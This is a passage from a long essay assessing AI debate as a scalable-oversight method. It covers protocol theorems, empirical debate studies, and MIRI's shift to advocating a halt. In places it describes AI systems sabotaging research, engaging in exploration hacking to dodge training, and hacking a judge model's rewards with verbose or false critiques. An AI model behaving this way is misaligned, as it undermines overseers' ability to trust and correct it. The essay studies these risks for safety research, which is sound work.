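
The prime number example supports her. Bob gives the same estimates whether the number is prime or not, and the rules barely reward Alice for being right. She wanted a protocol that could detect when debaters have a quick way to find the bad step. Mathematicians who read a proof that a primality test works can often see whether a lemma is plausible without checking every line, but they have no similar sense of what a large number's factors are.

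Her objection does not make the soundness result trivial. Rejecting every long argument gives a model no training signal on hard questions. Prover-estimator debate rewards stable honest arguments without requiring Bob to solve problems nobody can solve. Before 2025, no one had shown how to do this in a recursive debate between opponents of similar ability. The disagreement is mostly about how many important questions have stable arguments, which the paper does not answer.

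### A limit on better rules

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) went a good way towards settling what new rules could achieve. Its protocol, published in October, handles the same class of problems but is simpler. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument depends too much on small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random and continue.

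Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim by picking a paper at random, even if he doesn't know which ones Alice got wrong. If Alice says only 50 of the 99 support the assumption, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

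This removes two weaknesses of the 2025 protocol. Bob has an explicit method that works whatever Alice does, so training doesn't have to produce a special opponent for her. The guarantee also applies to every question, not just to the average. But Bob may need many attempts. In a debate with five levels, a one in four chance at each level gives him a one in 1,024 chance overall. Catching a false answer with 99% probability would therefore take about 4,700 debates, each of which may end with a human judgement. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so needed to check the whole tree, but 4,700 judgements is still a lot for one question.

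Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the entire argument, they need on the order of ρ^d judgements between them. For an argument of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000 and there is one level (d = 1). Being right at least three times in four then requires checking at least 500 steps. In this model, spot checks cannot protect against a single fatal error, as Barnes and Christiano had worried in 2020.

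The result depends on the assumption that each judgement reveals nothing about the others. Real judgements are related, and a model that understands a subject may spot a part of an argument that looks wrong without testing every step. The commenter had hoped a protocol could use this ability. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's knowledge of the subject, or some other way of opening the black box, could help him. The classical theorems on checking a powerful computer get much of their strength from access to the program that defines the right answer, and nobody has such a program for human judgement.

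Other theorists have looked for ways to check a single AI system without a second debater. The methods in Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) work, for instance, when a computation still gives the right result after a small fraction of the human judgements have been corrupted. According to Li and colleagues, that condition is a special case of theirs, although the single-system method also needs the whole computation fixed in advance. So some of the problems that debate can handle may not need a debate. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) also contains an impossibility result about debate, but that result concerns keeping the evidence for an answer secret from the opponent and the judge.

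### The rest of the safety argument

Even a perfect protocol would be only one part of a case that a system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which AISI researchers published a month before the prover-estimator paper, describes what else a developer would need. In its scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research, and the system might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results.

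One copy of the system answers researchers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper before the company resets the data centre. The company would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
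- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The company can tolerate that many errors without a disaster.

Prover-estimator debate is mainly relevant to the second claim. The first could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The AISI researchers did not know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas was to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back.

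The second claim also depends on accurate human judges. If people tend to disbelieve gloomy statements, Alice can choose her subclaims to exploit this, and Bob may be unable to stop her even if he predicts the judges correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention AISI work on systematic human errors and on preventing debaters from hiding information in the subclaims they choose.

AISI's research agenda follows from gaps like these. A complexity theorist can look for a better protocol, a machine learning researcher can study exploration hacking, and a psychologist can study how judges make mistakes. The researchers wrote that nobody could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch, but they hoped gradual progress on each part would change this.

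Separate solutions developed this way may not fit together, which is close to what Yudkowsky said about Christiano's scheme in 2018. A protocol that requires a few stable subclaims at a time could be poorly suited to the questions researchers most need answered, even if it works as proved. The sketch lists the assumptions in one place, which makes such conflicts easier to notice but cannot resolve them.

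### Is a clear problem a good reason to continue?

In the sketch, Irving and his colleagues wrote that they believed the forthcoming protocol avoided obfuscated arguments, which would be substantial progress. In 2026 Irving said there was still no good solution. Both statements make sense given the theorem. The protocol prevents a false argument from winning just because nobody can find its flaw, but it does not help with true arguments that are fragile, or with knowledge that a model cannot break into questions it can answer.

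A precise problem attracts able researchers whether or not it matters. A complexity theorist can prove an interesting result about debate without believing that anyone will train a model this way, so the number of papers is weak evidence that the approach is promising. Soares's objection that even a perfect training signal would not be enough also applies, because these theorems only describe which behaviour a game rewards. The sketch tries to address part of this objection through continued training and tolerance for errors, but the protocols do not address it.

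Still, the theory was a sound reason to continue after 2020. Nobody yet knew whether any rules could help an honest debater with limited computing power, and a negative answer would have been a strong reason to abandon recursive debate. The work produced a discouraging result in October 2026, but it also replaced a general worry about long arguments with a condition that researchers can look for in real arguments.

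Li and colleagues have shown that more protocols of the same kind can gain little while human judgement remains a black box, so the case for designing them is now weaker. How to use what Bob knows is still a good question for theorists, but it takes experiments to find out whether important questions have stable arguments and whether models can learn to give them. The commenter, apparently Barnes, made a similar point in 2025, saying she was less excited about pure theory than about finding out whether debate protocols work in practice.

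## Experiments that could be run on existing models

To test debate on existing models, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer alone but whose answers the researchers know. They take questions with an answer key and put the judge at a disadvantage. They can hide a text from the judge that the debaters have read, or choose a judge less skilled than the debaters. Then they count how often the judge picks the right answer.

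Most of these experiments compare three conditions:

- An unaided judge sees only the question and the possible answers.
- A judge with a single adviser hears one expert argue for one answer and can ask questions. Researchers call this consultancy, and they usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.
- In a debate, two experts defend opposite answers.

If judges do better with a debate than alone, the arguments helped, and if they also do better than with a single adviser, adding an opponent helped. The single adviser represents the worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model has learned to sound right to people who cannot check it.

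### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing oversight methods on tasks where a model has more knowledge than ordinary people but less than experts. She called this design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. Doctors would then score the advice.

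*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first attempt at this, a simplified version run at Anthropic. An answer key replaced the experts, and the participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered high-school to professional-level exam questions from MMLU. The other answered reading comprehension questions about long stories from QuALITY, with five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. Each group had five people, and each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without.

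On the exam questions, people working alone averaged 57%, the model's best score was 66%, and people using the model averaged 75%. On the stories, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates put expert performance at about 90% on the exam questions and 94% on the stories. So people could do better just by talking with an unreliable model than they or the model could alone. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning.

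These averages leave out one person from each group who did so well alone that the model could add little. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design needs people who know less than the model, but this probably made the model look more helpful. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible in the situation the experiment was meant to imitate. Of the participants' pooled answers with the highest possible confidence, 19% were wrong on the exam questions and 12% on the stories.

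The experiment did not involve debate, but it gave people who wanted to study debate a way to score it. Bowman's group at New York University was soon using the same stories.

### Debates about science fiction

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns between people on QuALITY in 2022, but the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) allowed longer debates. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which software marked as genuine. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and could end the debate at any time, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

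Because the stories were fiction, judges could not rely on what they already knew, and in 91% of the debates they began within five percentage points of even odds. Nineteen people, 12 of them student debaters, completed 413 sessions. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% with a single human adviser. Debates were about a third shorter than sessions with an adviser and revealed on average only 3.5% of the story.

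With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of sessions with one adviser. GPT-4 quoted too little of the story and repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

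Michael and colleagues interpret these results as showing a trend in which more skilful experts make debate more accurate and single advisers more misleading. Supporters of debate would hope for this, but the evidence is weak. The differences between GPT-4's results and those of the human debaters were not statistically significant, and the researchers had added the single-adviser condition and GPT-4 several months into the study.

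In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed evidence that could have helped, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. These mistakes were encouraging because better debaters and more patient judges might avoid them. But Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a more skilful dishonest debater might also find tricks that the students had missed.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got debate to work with language models on similar questions. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 possible arguments, and a second step chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. This imitates, cheaply and crudely, what training a model to win might do. The 21 human judges who passed a selection stage were right in 88% of debates, and a language model that had not seen the story was right in 76%.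 The results from the two studies were:

| Debaters or advisers | Judges | Unaided | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters of different strengths. Debaters did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. But when the judge heard from only a single adviser, a more persuasive adviser led the judge to be wrong more often. These results were the best evidence so far for the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

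But the judge's only disadvantage in these debates was not having the text, and the debaters could quote from it. Khan and colleagues pointed out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. They also noted that their judges read whole transcripts, whereas judges in the 2018 proposal check only one small claim.

### When the judge can see everything

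A person supervising a much more capable system will often have the relevant text and still not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested debate on gaps in skill, as well as information, between debater and judge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The nine tasks had 128 questions each and included mathematics, logic and university-level science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four language models of different strengths judged.

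Debate did better than a single adviser on every kind of task. Whether it also did better than an unaided judge depended on what the judge was missing. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but every judge did best when it could read the article.

On text questions where the judge could see the same information as the debaters, most of the benefit of debate disappeared. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, debate made it less accurate. On questions that included images, there was no clear difference in accuracy between judging with debate and judging alone. Three rounds of argument were no better than one, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments did not help.

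Kenton and colleagues thought their comparison with a single adviser made debate look better than it should, because an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a set of studies of people working with AI advice, avoids this problem by letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. It also cites other researchers' criticism of using an adviser with an assigned answer as a benchmark.

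The DeepMind team had also tried that more realistic version. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the stronger model picked the right answer 84% of the time. With a single adviser, the judge was as easily convinced when the adviser was wrong as when it was right, so training on those verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes. Debate, which added an opponent arguing for the other answer, made judges slightly less accurate when the stronger model was right but much more accurate when it was wrong. For training, this may matter more than average accuracy, because oversight is meant to catch the stronger model's errors.

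### Training the debaters

None of the experiments above tested how training models to win debates affects the answers, although training was the purpose of the original proposal. Bowman described early work of this kind at Anthropic in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Each side wrote one long argument, and a version of Claude 2 judged them. As the debaters got better at winning, the judge became more accurate, though its accuracy was still poor. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training debaters against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy on the QuALITY stories.

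The strongest experiment with trained debaters came from Google DeepMind in August 2026. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, studied reward hacking, in which a model trained on another model's verdicts learns to exploit that judge's mistakes. The team used competition-style mathematics problems and kept the known answers out of training, using them only for measurement.

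One round of training went like this:

1. One copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution.
2. Another copy, Bob, writes a criticism of it.
3. A smaller model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. Both results update the same model, while the judge never changes.

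For comparison, the team trained the model with the same judge but without Bob. The model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, while training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

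Accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, which is a more useful result than the small difference of two percentage points. On a task with no answer key, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that does not depend on stopping training at the right moment.

The benefit depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs without a limit, they kept getting longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge preferred wordy arguments. The team then penalised him for exceeding a limit of between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think manipulating the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also recognise that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

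In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems, with worse results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections. The starting model could already solve most of the problems, which the DeepMind team thinks is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by cutting short its private reasoning. The two studies used different models, problems and training methods, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Because their results differed, developers cannot yet count on the DeepMind result.

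Experiments that don't train models have also begun to show when a critic helps. Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that debate improved a judge's accuracy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic helped, but that selecting its most successful arguments added little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports the result in its title for computer code and visual puzzles, where the judge can see both the task and the proposed answer and needs help only with checking it. The paper presents this as a test of one requirement for debate, not the whole safety argument.

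In 2024, debate clearly helped judges only when they were missing information. Evidence since then suggests that it can also help judges who lack skill, and that its main benefit may appear over many steps of training rather than in any single verdict.

### People who start out wrong

Most of the newer experiments use models as judges because models are cheap. The original proposal was for human judges, who bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each participant then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5,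 in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

The share of participants who chose the right answer to a specific question rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser made no significant difference. When participants answered a different question on the same subject after the debate, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit carrying over, but their test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is not evidence that it did.

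The main improvement is significant, but accuracy after the debate was still low. Guessing between the two answers would be right half the time. Based on the percentages, the group probably had about 92 people, so the margin of error is about ten points either way and accuracy after the debate may be no better than chance. Debate corrected some people's beliefs in this experiment but did not make them reliable judges.

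The results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also put judges into small panels. When the members of a panel were all alike, a correct minority gave way to an incorrect majority more often than the reverse. Companies that plan to use weaker models as judges therefore cannot assume that results from human judges will apply to those models, or that adding copies of the same judge will help.

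### Large samples or reliable answers

The 2020 human debates uncovered the problem of obfuscated arguments. In a 2025 online discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that the experiments since then had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that researchers had therefore done too little detailed work on it.

Collecting more debates of the same kind would not have helped much, because a short story rarely gives a dishonest debater room for an obfuscated argument. An honest debater who knows that a quotation is misleading can quote the next paragraph. When Michael and colleagues classified the debates that judges got wrong, only 4% were too confusing for an attentive judge to follow. The mathematics experiment had a similar limitation, because a strong critic can usually check a competition solution from beginning to end.

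The debates are also very short. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a few turns. People can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. He concluded that "we're not in the right regime yet", because a superintelligent system would not have this weakness. This may explain why extra rounds made no difference in the 2024 DeepMind experiments. If models cannot use a third turn well, experiments on them cannot show what a thirtieth would do. This limits what the experiments can show about obfuscated arguments, which depend on length.

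In its research agenda, UK AISI asks for work on some of these gaps. Its *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for a collection of questions on which a dishonest debater could successfully use an obfuscated argument. Its *Cognitive Science* notes that recent human debates have not used cross-examination, which was introduced in 2020 as a remedy for ambiguous language, and lists prover-estimator debate as untested. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central empirical question is how to build their recommendations into debates that train language models.

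Someone in the 2025 discussion suggested a test for stable arguments. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof would be natural in a textbook. It is unclear what independent pieces of evidence for such a claim would look like, so the question is a good test of whether debaters can find any.

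A commenter in the same discussion, apparently Beth Barnes, wanted experiments to test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the right answer with very high reliability. Most studies instead test whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, which requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving replied that he had recently been urging the same high standard on his colleague Jacob Pfau, and that it had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of those that followed.

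Sample-size calculations support her. A researcher needs about 250 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 74% to 84%. Ten careful debates can reveal a lot about whether debate meets her standard of being right 99% of the time. If three of the ten go wrong, the method almost certainly falls short, because a method that was 99% reliable would do that badly only about once in 9,000 sets of ten. Confirming that debate meets the standard is harder, because it takes about 300 debates without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

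None of the human experiments comes close to this standard. At 84% accuracy, a judge answering 20 separate questions has about a 3% chance of getting them all right. Judges can refuse to answer when they are unsure, as Bowman hoped, and in one of Khan and colleagues' conditions this raised accuracy to 94% on the 65% of questions that remained. But after months of practice, Bowman's judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, and he said there was no easy way to make the method really robust.

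The standard also has a drawback that Barnes did not discuss. Early versions of most technologies are unreliable, and researchers who counted only near-perfect results would have ignored the progress between 2023 and 2026. Comparisons with a baseline are a reasonable way to choose between two training methods, but they are poor evidence that a method is safe. Some of these papers come close to using them as such evidence when they call debate a promising or viable path to supervising much stronger systems.

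### Do the results carry over to stronger systems?

Critics of this research infer that progress on systems people can still judge is little evidence about systems they cannot. The experiments can test that inference only to a limited extent, because the gap between judges and debaters has changed over time.

The results favour the critics when the judge lacks skill rather than information. The short-story experiments of early 2024 would have led people to expect large gains on mathematics and science, but a few months later the DeepMind team found small gains or none. The trend with stronger debaters also weakened, as more persuasive models did not clearly make the judge more accurate on questions where no information was hidden. If the results did not carry over from short stories to exam questions, nobody should be confident that they will carry over to superintelligence.

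Failures have not reliably predicted later results either. GPT-4 debaters gave judges no advantage in 2023, but GPT-4 Turbo debaters with better methods gave them a large one a few months later. The single-verdict experiments of 2024 gave little indication of what training would do in 2026. Bad results may therefore show only that the debaters were weak, which makes such results easier for supporters to discount.

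Even in the 2026 training experiment, the gap between the judge and the model was modest. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model trained with debate reached about 75%. Irving told 80,000 Hours about a related danger in Go, where a program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. The DeepMind judge was also fixed. Bob's criticisms made the model take longer to start exploiting the judge, but the experiment cannot show whether they would also delay a far more capable model.

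Yudkowsky allowed that early failures can still teach something. Wordy critics have won by exploiting a judge, even though the models were far from superhuman, and developers would want to know about that failure at any level of ability. But a good result in these experiments is not a reason for confidence, because the strategies that would break debate may need more skill than today's debaters have.

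Irving agrees with much of this. He thinks training the newest models provides some information about the future, but not enough, so he wants to combine it with theory and with small experiments designed around a particular obstacle. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably doubt that anyone can identify the right obstacles in advance, but researchers already know about one, obfuscated arguments, and have designed few experiments to produce them.

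### What would count against debate

Kenton and colleagues came close to setting a test in 2024. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a clear advantage over the unaided judge, or even a result as good as reading the article directly, but that "we see neither". They remained optimistic because nobody had yet trained the debaters on these tasks and because the judges were accustomed to answering questions directly, not to judging debates. Both reasons were sensible, and the training results of 2026 partly support the first. But Kenton and colleagues gave these reasons after seeing the data, and they did not say which result would have changed their minds.

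Bowman listed blind spots in human judges among his doubts, but he did not say how large a blind spot would have to be before he gave up. He also thought the existing evidence on them was poor.

Several results ought to count heavily against debate. Dishonest debaters might keep winning on questions built to allow obfuscated arguments, even when honest debaters and judges have trained for them. Judges might become less accurate as training continues, whatever limits developers place on the players. Wells and colleagues' critic, which learned to win with false objections, and Bob before the word limit are small examples. Trained debaters might also still give no advantage over an unaided judge with the same time and computing power on tasks where the judge lacks only skill.

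No one in this literature appears to have committed in advance to abandoning debate after any of these results. When an experiment goes badly, researchers usually change the rules, as the DeepMind team did with its word limit. That is normal engineering, and it worked in that case. But without a stopping point, researchers could keep adjusting a failing method indefinitely.

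## The lack of a clearly better alternative

Researchers often keep working on a troubled method until they find a better one. By the end of 2020, debate and amplification had serious problems, but these were a good reason to abandon the two methods only if researchers had another approach that avoided the problems or was more likely to solve them.

### Christiano's comparison with agent foundations

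In his closing reply to Yudkowsky in the 2018 exchange that MIRI published, Christiano suggested that their disagreement was partly about the alternatives. The main alternative then was agent foundations. Its researchers studied, for example, how an agent could trust a successor it had designed, and how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

Christiano argued that this work would run into most of the same difficulties as his own. Whatever the approach, developers need to know which kinds of search inside a system cause trouble, prevent hidden optimisers from arising in systems about as smart as the people or machines supervising them, and solve the X-and-only-X problem. He expected agent foundations to help only a little with any of this, so it looked to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He thought researchers had not attacked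 the problems directly for nearly long enough to give up. He also thought philosophical questions were easier to work through as part of a concrete scheme than in the abstract.

The one exception Christiano allowed was that agent foundations might deal with the difficulties if the plan was to build advanced AI without large-scale machine learning. He considered doing without it a very serious handicap, and he wasn't sure this approach was a better bet than trying to prove that P and NP are different, a famous unsolved problem in computer science.

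If Christiano was right, moving people from amplification to agent foundations would have gained little. But a problem that two approaches share can be easier to solve with one than with the other. Someone who understood how goals work in an ideal agent might recognise a harmful search in a neural network sooner than someone who had only trained networks. Christiano stated his view on this point but did not argue for it at length.

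Critics answer that the least bad plan can still be useless. In a later online argument about Yudkowsky's pessimism, one commenter compared the situation to building a bridge to the moon. The builders can make a taller tower by replacing iron with steel, which looks like progress, but no bridge could ever work because the moon moves.

The comparison works only if we know the project is impossible, as we do with the bridge. Nobody has shown this for debate. The impossibility result of October 2026 covers protocols that treat human judgement as a black box, and Yudkowsky's arguments about superintelligence are reasons for doubt, not proofs. Still, the commenter identified a gap in Christiano's argument. To justify years of work, an approach needs not only weak competitors but also some chance of succeeding, or at least of producing useful knowledge if it fails.

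### MIRI's 2020 setback

MIRI had already tried something close to Christiano's exception. In 2017 it began a research programme that did not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. Nate Soares described the programme as a search for practical foundations for AI that people could align. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also moved too slowly, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive.

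MIRI announced this in December 2020, the same month that Barnes and Christiano published their account of obfuscated arguments. Both programmes were in trouble, but Barnes and Christiano had described a specific flaw in debate that other theorists could try to fix. MIRI had kept most of its 2017 programme private, so outsiders could not repair it or learn exactly where it had gone wrong.

MIRI's leaders also remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. This was consistent, since the failure of one plan doesn't make another more likely to work, but it made it harder for them to suggest what debate researchers should work on instead. Some MIRI staff were still trying to rescue the 2017 research, while others left or moved on to different experiments.

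Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, spent much of 2020 thinking about debate and devised two alternative versions of it. He also wrote a defence of imitation-based amplification. So even at the institute most associated with the criticism, someone who knew the arguments well thought these methods were worth his time.

### Yudkowsky's advice in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from anonymous invitees in an online chat that became public that November. One asked how he would reassign the researchers in the group if he were dictator. His first answer was "I don't know". He did not see a way out through hard work alone, and suggested preparing for a "miracle", meaning that some part of his picture of the world might turn out to be wrong in a helpful way. Later he asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment when he wasn't sure what to try himself.

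He did have a few ideas for machine learning experiments, which he called stupid, but they required a sizeable closed project staffed by trustworthy people, and he knew of none. He would have considered it a step forward if Anthropic had let him work with five particular employees on something separate from the rest of the company. He also wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep their discoveries secret without damaging their careers.

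Amplification's best-known critic thought the foundational ideas of its inventor, Christiano, were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the few people who had any. One of the critic's clearest recommendations was to find more people like Christiano, because he thought something might go right if there were ten more of them.

Someone at MIRI later gave a more practical list, which included looking for new approaches, recruiting physicists for their different perspective, and building teams that could take advantage of a breakthrough. The most concrete item was learning to understand the models that current training methods produce. Interpretability researchers were already working on this, but Yudkowsky expected the results of the best-known of them, Chris Olah, to be far too limited and to come far too late.

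A debate researcher who accepted all of this criticism in 2021 would have had little else to turn to. The closed project did not exist, and Yudkowsky expected interpretability to fail too. This does not make his criticism of debate wrong, since he had never claimed to have a better technical plan. But it weakens the charge of misdirected effort insofar as that charge assumes researchers could have done more good elsewhere.

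### MIRI's turn to policy

Another invitee asked Yudkowsky whether stirring up public fear might slow AI research. He was doubtful, asking what purpose a two-year delay would serve if everyone died at the end, and he worried that officials would use the fear to justify building their own systems. The idea reminded him of people who reason that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done.

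MIRI changed course in 2023, and said in its 2024 strategy update that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of them expected. Ordinary people and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. At one US Senate forum in 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability that AI could lead to doomsday.

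MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but added that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". Christiano had made the same kind of argument in 2018, and an opponent could answer MIRI with the same bridge-to-the-moon analogy. By 2024, then, MIRI could hardly fault others for pursuing an approach only because it looked less bad than the alternatives, though they disagreed about which approach that was.

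Not everybody at MIRI agreed with the change. In a note to the update, Lisa Thiergart wrote that research was what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to support safety standards, and she expected MIRI to have more effect in the next few years by influencing decision makers at the AI companies than by seeking major regulation.

MIRI's agent foundations team left in June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. By December 2025, according to an appeal to donors (MIRI, 2025), MIRI had a communications team of about seven people and a governance team, and it supported only "a small amount" of its own technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, close to what it had spent when technical research was its main work. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

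Christiano's comparison is therefore partly out of date. Agent foundations research continues outside MIRI, and Resolution plans to support it, but MIRI no longer offers it as the main alternative to debate. MIRI now proposes that nobody build the systems that debate would supervise.

### Halting AI development

In 2024 MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down". It wanted to persuade the major powers to stop the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. It wanted the ban to be temporary, because it thought never building smarter-than-human systems would be a tragedy. Until governments were ready to stop, MIRI asked them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws, controls on computing power and procedures needed to halt dangerous projects later.

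MIRI's governance researchers have since worked out the proposal in more detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several futures, including one close to the present and one in which countries use sabotage to slow each other down. It concludes that every path except an off switch followed by a halt appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications.

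Halting AI development is a real alternative to debate because it could prevent a disaster even if every technical method failed. It avoids relying on a judge to find the flaw in a long argument, or on good behaviour carrying over to superintelligence, but it requires rival governments to agree to stop and then enforce the agreement.

The two approaches need mostly different people. MIRI said in late 2025 that it wanted writers, spokespeople and people with policy experience. A complexity theorist who has spent years on proofs about debate would not be an obvious candidate for most of those jobs. The approaches do compete for some technical researchers, because MIRI's governance team also studies how to monitor computing power and verify how chips are used.

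Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments, which need technical advice and have far fewer people able to give it. He argued that the companies already have many safety researchers, so each additional one adds less. But researchers can also work on debate in government, as Irving did at AISI.

The overlap in funding is greater. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave MIRI money in 2020, when MIRI's work was mainly technical, and provided $1.6 million for its fundraiser in December 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), other donors gave $1.8 million, which left MIRI well short of its $6 million target. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.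 Some of this money might otherwise have paid for technical research.

But much of the money for the two approaches comes from different sources. MIRI estimated that 195 of the fundraiser's roughly 350 donors were new and that they provided 38% of the funds. It had not known how many of its former supporters would pay for communications and policy work. AISI's Alignment Project grants total several times MIRI's annual budget. If AISI had turned down every proposal about debate, the money would probably have gone to other research rather than a campaign for a halt.

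Even where people and money could move to a plan more likely to succeed, they might do more good where they are. Suppose ten theorists could raise debate's chance of success from 2% to 2.5%, but as campaigners could raise the chance of a halt only from 10% to 10.1%. Someone who accepted these invented numbers would think a halt five times as likely to succeed as debate, but could still advise those ten people to work on debate. Different numbers could reverse the advice, and nobody has good estimates of either effect.

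### Working on debate while asking for a slowdown

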